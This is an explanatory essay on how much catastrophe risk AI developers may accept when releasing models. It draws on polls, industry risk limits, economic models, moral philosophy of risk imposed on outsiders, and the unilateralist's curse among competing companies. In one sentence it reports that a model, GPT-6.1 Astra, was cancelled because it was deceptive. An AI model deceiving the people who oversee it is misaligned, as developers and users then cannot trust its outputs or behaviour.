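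Similarly, 64% of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC thought AI was developing too quickly (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Respondents to these polls did not have to choose the highest probability of harm they would accept. Someone who wants slower development could have a limit of 0.01% or 5%, depending on how dangerous they think AI is now.

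### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so questions about likelihood get lower figures. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The "don't care" in Jain's title is harsh, since people can care about extinction and still put the cost of living first.

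YouGov, a polling company, revised its questions about AI and extinction to avoid leading people. It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking how concerned people were, and it asked the second question only of people who hadn't called that outcome impossible. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction so respondents wouldn't think only about AI.

Survey answers can differ widely even when the wording is the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares responses to a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The students may be less worried, but differences in the surveys' timing and context could also explain the gap.

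Another problem with numerical questions is that people handle very small probabilities poorly. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, though the second is nearly twice as deadly. The larger count influenced them more than the rate did. People also tend to treat a very unlikely event as either impossible or much more likely than it is, and few have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.5% and 0.05%.

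It is therefore risky to infer an exact limit from the Australian answers. Someone who rejects a 1% chance of catastrophe might also reject 0.01% because she is reacting to the word "catastrophe" rather than the probability. Researchers could test this by offering two groups the same ten-year delay, which would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% for one group and from 0.5% to 0.05% for the other. The second delay would prevent only a tenth as much risk. If about 80% of each group supported the delay, respondents would be reacting to the tenfold improvement rather than the amount of risk prevented. Directors may be no better at distinguishing between small probabilities, which would be a problem for a board whose members' tolerances all lie between 0.1% and 2%.

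### The limits in other industries

CFG, a European think tank, studied nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. AI has no equivalent. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded one developer 0% on whether it had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable.

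The aviation and nuclear limits that Ziosi and colleagues cite are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour applies to each type of catastrophic failure. Regulators originally assumed about 100 such types per aircraft, which gives 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for the whole plane. A passenger who flies 50 hours a year would face a risk of about 1 in 200,000 a year from these failures. The British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is 20 times as high, but it is the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and operators must still reduce risks below it as far as is reasonably practicable.

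British regulators also distinguish between people who work with a danger and people who live near it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (2001), sets the limit on workers' risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. Workers are paid to take the risk and have some control over it, while members of the public have it imposed on them.

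Limits on each person's risk can fail to account for how many people would die at once. Suppose an AI release has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity at random. Each person's chance of dying is then 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, which is within the British limit for the public. Yet the catastrophe would kill about 80 million people. The British guidance therefore separately limits a single site's risk of killing 50 or more people at once to 1 in 5,000 a year.

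Even the most cautious of the five directors would accept five times the 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) limit from a single release, and the harm could be far worse. This comparison depends on the example's invented values, and a successful AI model might do more good than a chemical plant. Still, a board that adopted any of the five tolerances would struggle to get a license under the rules for other dangerous industries.

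### Voluntary and imposed risks

The idea that people accept more risk when they choose it goes back to a 1969 article by Chauncey Starr, an American engineer. Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity, and compared them with the money value of the benefits. For similar benefits, people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

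If Starr's ratio applied to AI, a risk that executives would willingly run themselves could be far too high to impose on outsiders. But Starr assumed that people find the risks they live with acceptable, when they may not know how dangerous an activity is or may be unable to make it safer. In 1975 Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that the numerical results depended heavily on how the data were handled.

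In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Respondents thought many existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption. They accepted more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, but they also cared whether a danger was familiar, whether they could control it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Skiing differs from nuclear power in all of these ways, so Starr's factor of 1,000 can't be due to choice alone. An AI catastrophe would be involuntary, unfamiliar, hard to control and possibly enormous. These are reasons to expect low public tolerance, but they don't provide a reliable multiplier.

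### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk would be worth taking for very large benefits, a question on which surveys and industry limits provide little evidence. He considers a planner who wants to maximize everyone's total expected utility and can adopt an AI that makes people much richer but might immediately kill them all.

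The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit. Jones sets the utility of being dead at 0. He also uses values common among economists to assume that a year of life for an average American is worth six times their annual consumption.

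With γ = 2, and today's average consumption counted as 1, these assumptions give the formula:

utility per year = 7 − 1/consumption

In Jones's model, an average person has a utility of 6 today and could never have more than 7, even with infinite wealth. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, the planner would accept up to about a 14% chance of extinction to reach 7 immediately. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, so people would eventually get much of the benefit anyway. After discounting, the future is worth 325 without AI and 350 with infinite consumption, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350, or about 7.1%.

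Jones also considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, and one that halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept in each case.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
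| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ rises from about 1 to 2, the acceptable risk from faster growth falls from 35% to 4.9%, because being much richer adds little to an already comfortable life. The acceptable risk rises again if people also live longer. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern how long people live, so the benefit of longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

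Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the extinction risk a planner will accept. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that the planner values. If the AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because so many future people would live longer. Accepting a risk that high is a reason to doubt the model's assumptions, especially its adding up of well-being across people who may never exist.

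Jones acknowledges other limits. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. It also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing for safety work and finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

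*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead calculates how much consumption a planner would give up for safety. In its scenarios, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 70% or more of consumption every year. Both models use expected utility, so γ describes how people value consumption, not the extra weight that Buchak's theory gives to bad outcomes. Adding her risk function with k = 2 to Jones's 7.1% case would roughly halve the acceptable risk, to 3.6%.

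In Jones's model, rich people should be less willing than poor people to risk death for higher living standards. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption as the reward, someone who consumes ten times the average would accept only about a 0.7% risk of death, while someone who consumes half the average would accept about 14%. A wealthy executive who considered only her own consumption and survival should therefore be more cautious than most of the public. If she isn't, she may be hoping for a longer life, or for things that money can't easily buy, such as being the first to build a world-changing technology.

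## Whose risk tolerance should count when outsiders bear the harm?

An executive who wants to be the first to build a world-changing technology may accept more risk than the people it could harm would accept. She could follow her own attitude to risk, an attitude that morality requires of everyone who chooses for others, or the attitudes of the outsiders, which she would have to find out. The philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out these three answers in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. To keep the question separate from disputes about facts and values, Thoma assumes that the person choosing and the person at risk agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome would be.

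The five directors already agree on both. Suppose the outsiders agree too, and that they would suffer the catastrophe. How much risk the board tolerates then depends on whose attitude to risk it applies.

| Attitude the board applies | Highest acceptable p | Result at p = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| The directors' own, by majority vote | about 0.50% | release |
| Risk neutrality, required of everyone | about 0.99% | release |
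| The most cautious reasonable attitude, required of everyone (k about 2.6) | about 0.38% | hold |
| The outsiders' own, if one with k = 10 has a veto | about 0.10% | hold |

### The directors' own attitudes

The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that people who choose for others may be more cautious than the others would be for themselves, because a bad outcome would happen "on my watch". *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that feeling responsible isn't enough to justify this caution. If a director counts her own distress among the harms, she is no longer choosing purely on the outsiders' behalf. Bovens needs the stronger claim that whoever has to decide is entitled to choose the attitude to risk. But then a bold director could say that she couldn't bear to deny people a great benefit on her watch, and she would have as much right to her attitude as a cautious director has to hers.

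Letting directors use their own attitudes to risk also fits how people behave. Polman and Wu found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. If there is a duty to defer, people regularly break it. But people break many duties, so this is only weak evidence against such a duty.

The result is arbitrary for outsiders, because replacing the boldest director with a very cautious one would reverse the board's decision at 0.4% without changing anything about the model or the outsiders.

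### Buchak's cautious default

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) implies that when nobody knows the outsiders' attitudes to risk, every director should use the same cautious attitude. Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would ease a pulled muscle a little. You could reasonably choose either for your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice.

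She adds that heat would be right if a pulled muscle were very unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that complete relief is worth 10, mild pain 5, moderate pain 3 and intense pain 0. A risk-neutral person would use heat if the chance of a pulled muscle was below about 58%. With k = 2.6, roughly Buchak's limit on reasonable caution, heat is right only if that chance is below about 36%.

When you choose for someone else, Buchak thinks you should follow their attitude to risk if you know it. If you don't, you should use the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable, because you should take a risk for someone only if no reasonable person could reject it as too risky. She treats tastes differently. If you're buying ice cream for someone whose preferences you don't know, you can pick either chocolate or vanilla, and it would help to learn that most people prefer chocolate. But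 learning that most people would take a gamble wouldn't justify taking it for someone else if a sizeable minority would refuse.

This default would end the split on the board. All five directors would vote to release the model at a 0.3% risk, including the two who would refuse that risk for themselves, and all five would vote to hold it at 0.4%.

However, the directors could still disagree about what is reasonable. Buchak holds that someone who never drives for fear of an accident can be coherent, because her risk function meets the formal conditions, but is unreasonable, because she neglects everything that might go well. Buchak accepts that no precise line separates reasonable attitudes from unreasonable ones. Her rough limit on caution also gives a board little guidance on rare disasters. The risk function r(q) could, for instance, rise steadily from 0 to 0.33 as q goes from 0 to 0.99,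 then climb steeply to 1. This function stays within her limit but lowers the tolerance in the example from 0.38% to about 0.015%.

Outsiders can also lose out when a board is cautious. If the board holds the model back at 0.4%, anyone with k = 2 or less misses a chance they would have taken. Philosophers disagree about what this means for people who are already badly off. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Hecht argues that it can be right to gamble on someone's behalf if the gamble might give them a minimally decent life, while Jonker thinks such people's vulnerability is a reason for extra caution. A patient dying of a disease that a new model might help cure could reasonably agree with Hecht.

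### Caution and fairness between people

Buchak herself took up this objection in her *Jack Smart Lecture* of July 2026, granting that the cautious default "lacks justification" as it stands. She asked why we are not allowed to impose a risk on someone who hasn't agreed to it, yet are allowed to withhold a chance of an equally large benefit. Her answer connects risk with fairness between people.

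The figures for the start-up that Buchak compared with a dull job can also describe a society, because a policy gives different people different results, much as a gamble gives one person different results in different possible futures. Suppose 20% of people are scraping by with a utility of 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6, and 1% have 7. The average is 4.01, slightly better than if everyone had 4. But if we use r(q) = q² to give extra weight to the worse off, the society's value is 3.10, and it would be better for everyone to have 4.

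Buchak suggests thinking of a person at risk as many possible future selves. At a risk estimate of 0.4%, an outsider gains from the release in 996 of every 1,000 possible futures and suffers the catastrophe in four. Releasing the model makes those four selves far worse off to benefit the other 996, who would have been fine without it. Holding the model back only denies those 996 a benefit. If worse-off selves have a stronger claim, as worse-off people may, that would explain why imposing a risk seems worse than withholding a chance of benefit.

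*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* raises two problems with earlier versions of this argument. First, concern for the unlucky selves should also justify caution on behalf of someone known to like risk, yet Buchak would defer to that person's preference. Second, the argument may be circular. In 2017, Buchak imagined people choosing a society without knowing who they would be in it, and she used the cautious default to argue that they would favor the worse off. She can't then use concern for the worse off to justify the default.

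In a conference talk before the lecture, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for choosing for others, whether or not the chooser knows their attitudes. In the lecture, she argued that the principles for risk and for distribution support each other. This might reassure someone who already accepts one of them, but a risk-neutral utilitarian rejects both and has no obvious reason to accept either.

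Others doubt the connection. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Buchak's approach faces a well-known complaint against utilitarianism, that it blurs the distinction between persons. Nebel (2021) argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that following her approach can mean overriding preferences that everyone shares and choosing options that guarantee a worse distribution.

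Ordinary moral judgment may not favor caution as clearly as the shoulder example suggests. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people about cases such as a storm rescue, in which a captain can save 45 of the 50 people on an island, chosen by lottery, or take a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Across several such cases, the least popular view was that morality requires the safe option. The survey is weak evidence, since about half of the 400 participants failed an attention check. It also tests something different from Buchak's rule, because each person on the island has a 90% chance of survival under either option, and the captain's choice affects only how many people live or die together.

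### Following the outsiders' attitudes

If a board knew the outsiders' attitudes to risk, it could follow those instead of using a default. Defenders of this approach argue that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which risks are in her interest. Some add that overriding that attitude is paternalistic, just as overriding her values would be.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* explains that both arguments depend on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the patient would rather lose two years of life for certain than face a 10% chance of losing 18, but her doctor takes the gamble for her and she loses nothing. If she valued safety for its own sake, the doctor still deprived her of something. But if she was cautious only as a way to pursue a long life, she got everything she wanted.

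Buchak thinks that risk attitudes are ways of pursuing other goals, which makes it harder for her to explain why anyone should defer to another person's risk attitude. A shopper who always picks the left-hand one of two identical lettuces also has a way of pursuing a goal, but handing him the other lettuce doesn't wrong him. A risk attitude may matter more than that, perhaps as part of a person's character. But a cautious person might be happy for someone acting on her behalf to take more risk than she would.

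Buchak and Nebel have since argued that if reasonable attitudes to risk rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for a person, whatever her own attitude. At a risk estimate of 0.6%, the risk-neutral director would release the model and the director with k = 2 would hold it back, and both attitudes are reasonable by Buchak's standard. On this view, an outsider with k = 2 couldn't claim that the release was against her interests, though she could still object that nobody had respected her wishes.

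The case for deferring to someone's risk tolerance is strongest when acting on their behalf, as a relative does when following a patient's instructions. Outsiders have given the board no instructions, and it can't expose each of them to a different level of risk. If their attitudes vary as much as the directors' do, releasing a model with a 0.3% risk would expose two-fifths of them to a risk they would refuse, while holding it back would deny the rest a chance they would take. Giving everyone a veto would let the most cautious person set the limit for everyone else.

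Scharding also considers it unworkable to honor every individual's attitude, and suggests that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. If outsiders had the same mix of attitudes as the five directors, this would set the same 0.27% limit as averaging the directors' risk functions did. The board would then hold back a model with a 0.3% risk, even though most outsiders would want it released.

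### When respect conflicts with welfare

Deference can create problems even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. In an example from Mogensen, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have k = 2, so each values the toss at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But the toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, so someone who cared only about the total would toss the coin against both their wishes.

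Simon Blessenohl published a general version of this conflict in 2020. Mogensen adapts another example from Nebel to show that caring about equality isn't enough to avoid the conflict, although it gives a reason against the coin toss, which leaves one person with nothing. The example uses the Allais lotteries, with 100 tickets and one draw.

| Ticket drawn | Option E | Option F |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 |
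| 90–99 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million |
| 100 | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 |

Option F gives Afryea a certain $1 million and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. If they have the usual Allais preferences, both prefer F to E. Yet on every ticket, E and F lead to the same pair of incomes, sometimes with the names swapped. Anyone who thinks it doesn't matter who gets which income must therefore consider the two options equally good, however much she cares about equality. She can choose F out of respect for the two people, but not because it leads to better results.

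Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, shows that if respecting people's attitudes to risk comes first, welfare can't be all that makes one outcome better than another. Suppose two people are ill. One medicine will completely cure one of them and do nothing for the other, and each is equally likely to be cured. Another medicine will half-cure both. If both people are bold and prefer the first medicine, respecting them means treating one cure as better than two half-cures, but if both are cautious and prefer the second, it means treating two half-cures as better. Each medicine leads to the same final welfare whether the people are bold or cautious.

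Cibinel assumes that both people are rational and have the same evidence as the person choosing, so nobody can dismiss their agreement as spurious. He then proves that any theory that counts something besides welfare must either neglect the value of welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even when nothing is uncertain. According to PhilPeople, an online database of philosophers, Cibinel has since defended a theory that can favor a smaller gain for one person over a larger gain for another.

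The five-director example avoids this conflict because all outsiders gain or lose together. In a more realistic release, some might gain while others lose. Suppose a model will help defenders in one country and attackers in another, and nobody can tell beforehand which country's attackers it will help. Every outsider might then reject the release, even if it were certain to do more good than harm in total.

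### People who may never exist

Buchak extends her default to future people, whose attitudes to risk nobody can know. She thinks decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy, should give much more weight to the worse possible results. Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that, for people who want to maximize total welfare, extreme caution about the future might count in favor of extinction. Such caution therefore might not rule out releasing models that could cause human extinction, even if a board expects it to.

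Human survival is a gamble because the future could go very badly. Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a good future worth +100 and a 40% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −50, while extinction is worth 0. These figures are invented, and simpler than Pettigrew's model. The expected utility of survival is +40, but a cautious planner with k = 2.6 would value it at about −10 and so prefer extinction. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He thinks the result casts doubt on combining a theory of value with a theory of risk and accepting whatever conclusion follows, as some advocates of prioritizing the far future do.

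Pettigrew suggests averaging people's risk functions, giving more weight to the cautious, and applying the result to total welfare. Mogensen replies that this can't be a way of respecting people's attitudes, because it would mean tossing the coin that Afryea and Beom-seok both reject. Pettigrew had already answered that anyone who maximizes total welfare must sometimes override unanimous wishes. Mogensen argues only that respect for the people overridden can't be the reason for requiring this, not that it is always wrong.

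Respect seems to require the planner to calculate in a different order, first valuing each person's prospects by that person's own attitude to risk and then adding the results. People who want to maximize total welfare can't accept this method, because the planner would refuse the coin toss and leave a lower total for certain. Mogensen argues that the method also fails when a decision affects who will exist. To value Csaba's prospects, the planner needs to know his welfare in every possible outcome, but he has no level of welfare, not even zero, in an outcome where he doesn't exist.

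The planner could instead value people's prospects assuming that a particular population exists, and then allow for the risk of getting a different one. Mogensen credits Tim Williamson with an example of how this goes wrong. The three states in the table are equally likely, and everyone has k = 2.

| State | Option G | Option H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 |
| 2 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 |
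| 3 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 |
| Value by this method | about 6.7 | about 4.6 |

Option H differs only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3, without making anyone else worse off. It scores lower because states 2 and 3 now have the same population, so the method treats them as one event. In that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each face a gamble between 10 and 0, and the method gives each person's prospects a lower value because of the risk.

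A board could avoid these problems by applying the method only to people who are certain to exist. Buchak's default could still protect people alive today from a dangerous release. But it wouldn't cover future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct, so a board would need another reason to consider them. Mogensen says he knows of no principle that respects people's risk attitudes and also gives acceptable results when the population can vary, though someone might still find one.

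### Acting for one user or for many

The right attitude to risk may also depend on how many decisions someone is responsible for. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a "moral proxy problem" for AI systems that make choices on people's behalf. A self-driving car could act for its owner, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of cars.

Suppose an AI system that coordinates rescues can send a team to one accident, where the team will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who has to settle 100 such choices in advance can save 100 people for certain, or 150 on average with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Choosing the certain rescue every time then looks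 much too cautious.

Thoma's driving example has the same structure. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

A system that acts for its user should therefore be able to match the user's caution, perhaps through an adjustable setting, while one that acts for its designer should be risk-neutral. Thoma finds serious problems either way. Letting users choose will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. If designers choose, they take over decisions that individuals used to make, and users must live with results they wouldn't have chosen. Responsibility also becomes harder to share, because a designer can object to being blamed for the total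 number of deaths, and an owner can object to being blamed for one maneuver that looks reckless. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines the same problem for AI agents, including how to match their risk attitudes to users' and what limits society and designers should set.

An AI company could use Thoma's argument to justify being risk-neutral about small, separate harms from a release, such as occasional bad medical advice in millions of conversations, because the total is fairly predictable. The argument doesn't extend to a catastrophe that affects everyone at once, because it relies on independent cases in which good and bad luck tend to even out. If a company made ten releases, each with a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, most of the danger would still lie in the roughly 3% chance of a single catastrophe. Luck would start to even out only after thousands of releases,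 and 10,000 releases would cause 30 catastrophes on average.

### Rights, consent and compensation

Some moral theories don't start from anyone's preferences about risk. To compare them, suppose a release would give everyone on Earth one extra day of healthy life and a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying now. For someone with 40 years left, the risk shortens life by about 3.5 hours on average, leaving a net gain of about 20 hours. These odds could mean either that the release is practically certain to kill about 80,000 people at random or that it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone.

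*Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* (Burri 2022) explains that utilitarians usually compare options by their expected value. On this view, the release with scattered deaths is better than holding the model because it gives people almost seven times as many years of life as it takes away, though a safer release might be better still. The release that might kill everyone does the same expected harm to people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. A utilitarian who counts those lives would probably reject that release.

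Many people think we have a right not to be exposed to serious risks, even if no harm results. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire and she never does it again, but what she did still matters morally. A right against every such risk would forbid driving as well as the AI release.

Robert Nozick considered the less absolute view that a risk violates someone's rights only if the probability of harm is high enough. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, the release would violate nobody's rights. But if the deaths were scattered, the company would release the model knowing that about 80,000 people would die.

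The strength of a right against risk is also unclear. Philosophers often measure a right's strength by how much harm violating it does, so a right against torture is stronger than a right against a slap. Some therefore argue that risk is itself a harm, because it frustrates people's desires or their autonomy. Bowen disagrees. On the standard account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, and he argues that risk alone rarely, if ever, does this. If so, a right against risk must have some other basis.

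This also affects compensation. If the release risks killing everyone but nothing happens, there may be no harm to compensate. If the deaths are scattered, the company can pay the victims' families but not the victims. It could instead compensate everyone in advance, and the extra day of life partly does this. A risk-neutral person would need 3.5 extra hours to offset the risk, and someone with k = 2.6 would need about nine, so a day is more than enough for both. Someone with k = 10 would need about 35 hours, which is more than a day.

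Even generous payment may not be enough if people can't refuse it. If release required everyone's consent, a single refusal would block it, and among eight billion people someone would surely refuse. Individuals can decide some risks for themselves, such as how cautiously their own car drives, but a person who declines to use an AI model can still die in a pandemic that someone else used the model to start.

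### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists hold that we should live by rules we can justify to each person separately, without adding up small benefits to many people to outweigh a great loss to one. They disagree about when to apply this test. Aaron James and Johann Frick apply it to people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. At that point, almost everyone can expect to gain from the release, so the release seems justifiable to them, whether the deaths would be scattered or shared. A person with k = 10 could object that the risk is too great for her, so we would still have to decide whose attitude to risk should count.

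Other contractualists apply the test to the outcome. If the deaths are scattered, each victim loses 40 years so that other people can each gain a day. No survivor would have had nearly as strong a complaint about missing that day, so the release fails. But almost any useful activity on a large scale kills someone, so this test might also rule out driving and vaccination. It also gives a strange result when everyone shares the same danger. The release harms nobody in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, so it fails the test only in the remaining case. A release that might end humanity would therefore almost certainly pass, even though one that causes scattered deaths, which humanity would survive, is certain to fail.

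James Lenman, another contractualist, compares a country driver who imposes a 1 in a million risk of death on local people with someone who sets off explosions in his kitchen and imposes a 1 in 10 risk on his neighbors. Both are as careful as they can be, but only the driver has taken sufficient precautions, because his remaining risk is small enough. By this reasoning, an AI company's best efforts to make a model safe wouldn't by themselves justify releasing it.

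Burri objects that Lenman stipulates these probabilities, which real people rarely know. If dog walkers in some country cause one serious injury per million hours, the owner of a pit bull still doesn't know the risk of walking her own dog on her own street, because her situation differs from the average in ways she can't measure. If that exact risk determined whether the walk was permissible, there would often be no answer. Burri would let her use the average if she treats it as an average and also considers what the numbers leave out. A board releasing a new kind of AI model has a harder problem because it has no average to start from. Outsiders could therefore dispute the figure of 1 in 100,000 before they disagreed about any of these principles.

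## What happens when several companies decide separately?

Even after a board settles whose risk tolerance to apply, it controls only its own company's models. Several companies now build models of similar ability, so if one holds a model back for fear of misuse, another may release one that gives attackers the same help.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what can go wrong when any member of a group can act for everyone. Suppose each member wants what is best for all, judges a proposed action independently, and goes ahead if it seems good. If the action is actually harmful, one mistaken judgment is enough to make it happen. Such a mistake becomes likelier as the group grows, so the group acts too often even though nobody in it is selfish or biased. One of the paper's examples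 is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could also have done.

If each of N actors has an independent chance p of misjudging a harmful action as good, the formula is:

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five companies each have a 10% chance of error, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases the harmful model. With ten companies, the chance is 65%.

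These figures are too high if the companies make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same test and reach the same verdict, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The chance of a harmful release is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 41%, or about 25%. But shared mistakes also make it more likely that all five companies miss the danger, leaving none to warn the others. That happens about 5% of the time in this example, compared with 0.001% if the companies always judge independently.

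The most willing company can also decide for everyone even when nobody has made a mistake. If the five directors from the example each ran a separate company, and all knew that a release carried a 1.5% risk of catastrophe, four would hold back, but the one with k = 0.5 would release and expose everyone to the risk. The industry's tolerance for risk is therefore 1.97%, almost four times the 0.50% that the same people would have if they voted as one board. A larger industry is more likely to include a leader that bold. If each company's leader is equally likely to have any of the five attitudes, the chance that at least one has the boldest is 67% with five companies and 89% with ten.

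Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption fits a model that could help people attack hospitals, because the attackers don't care which company made it. It fits less well when the problem is a flaw in one model, such as the deceptiveness that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because rivals' models may not have the same flaw.

### Ways to lift the curse

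The companies could share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts, so that one company's tests can reveal a danger a rival missed. But companies guard their methods, and details of how a model attacks computers may be dangerous to share. People can also still disagree after hearing all the evidence and reasoning, as the forecasters did after arguing about AI for eight weeks.

Companies that can't talk to each other could each correct for the unilateralist's curse on their own. The idea comes from auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A careful bidder works out what the item is probably worth if her estimate is the highest, and bids no more than that. Like the directors who voted strategically, a company should assume that its choice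 is decisive and ask whether it would still release a model if every other company had decided to hold. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the value of an action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if the estimated value is above 0, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1.

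The third remedy is to let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The actors could defer to an existing law, to a majority vote, or even to the tallest person among them. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed after participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

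To see how much these remedies could help, suppose 2% of models are harmful, and five companies each judge any model correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. As before, releasing a harmful model causes a loss of 10,000 and releasing a safe one brings a gain of 100.

| How the five companies decide | Harmful models released | Safe models released | Average value per model |
|---|---|---|---|
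| Any one can release, using its own judgment | 41% | almost 100% | about 16 |
| Any one can release, but each corrects for the curse | 17% | 87% | about 51 |
| One company decides for all | 10% | 90% | about 68 |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 99% | about 95 |
| Any one can block | 0.001% | 59% | about 58 |

In the second row, a company that thinks a model is safe releases it only 37% of the time, which gives the best average result if all five companies follow the same rule. A real company would demand stronger evidence instead of deciding at random.

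*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse depends on how the actors reason, and that people mistake it for a flaw in collective action itself. The table partly supports this. Correcting for the curse triples the average value, but a vote does much better because it uses all five judgments. The correction also deals only with errors. If the boldest of the five directors knows that the others are holding back because they are more cautious, he learns nothing new about the model and has no reason to reconsider.

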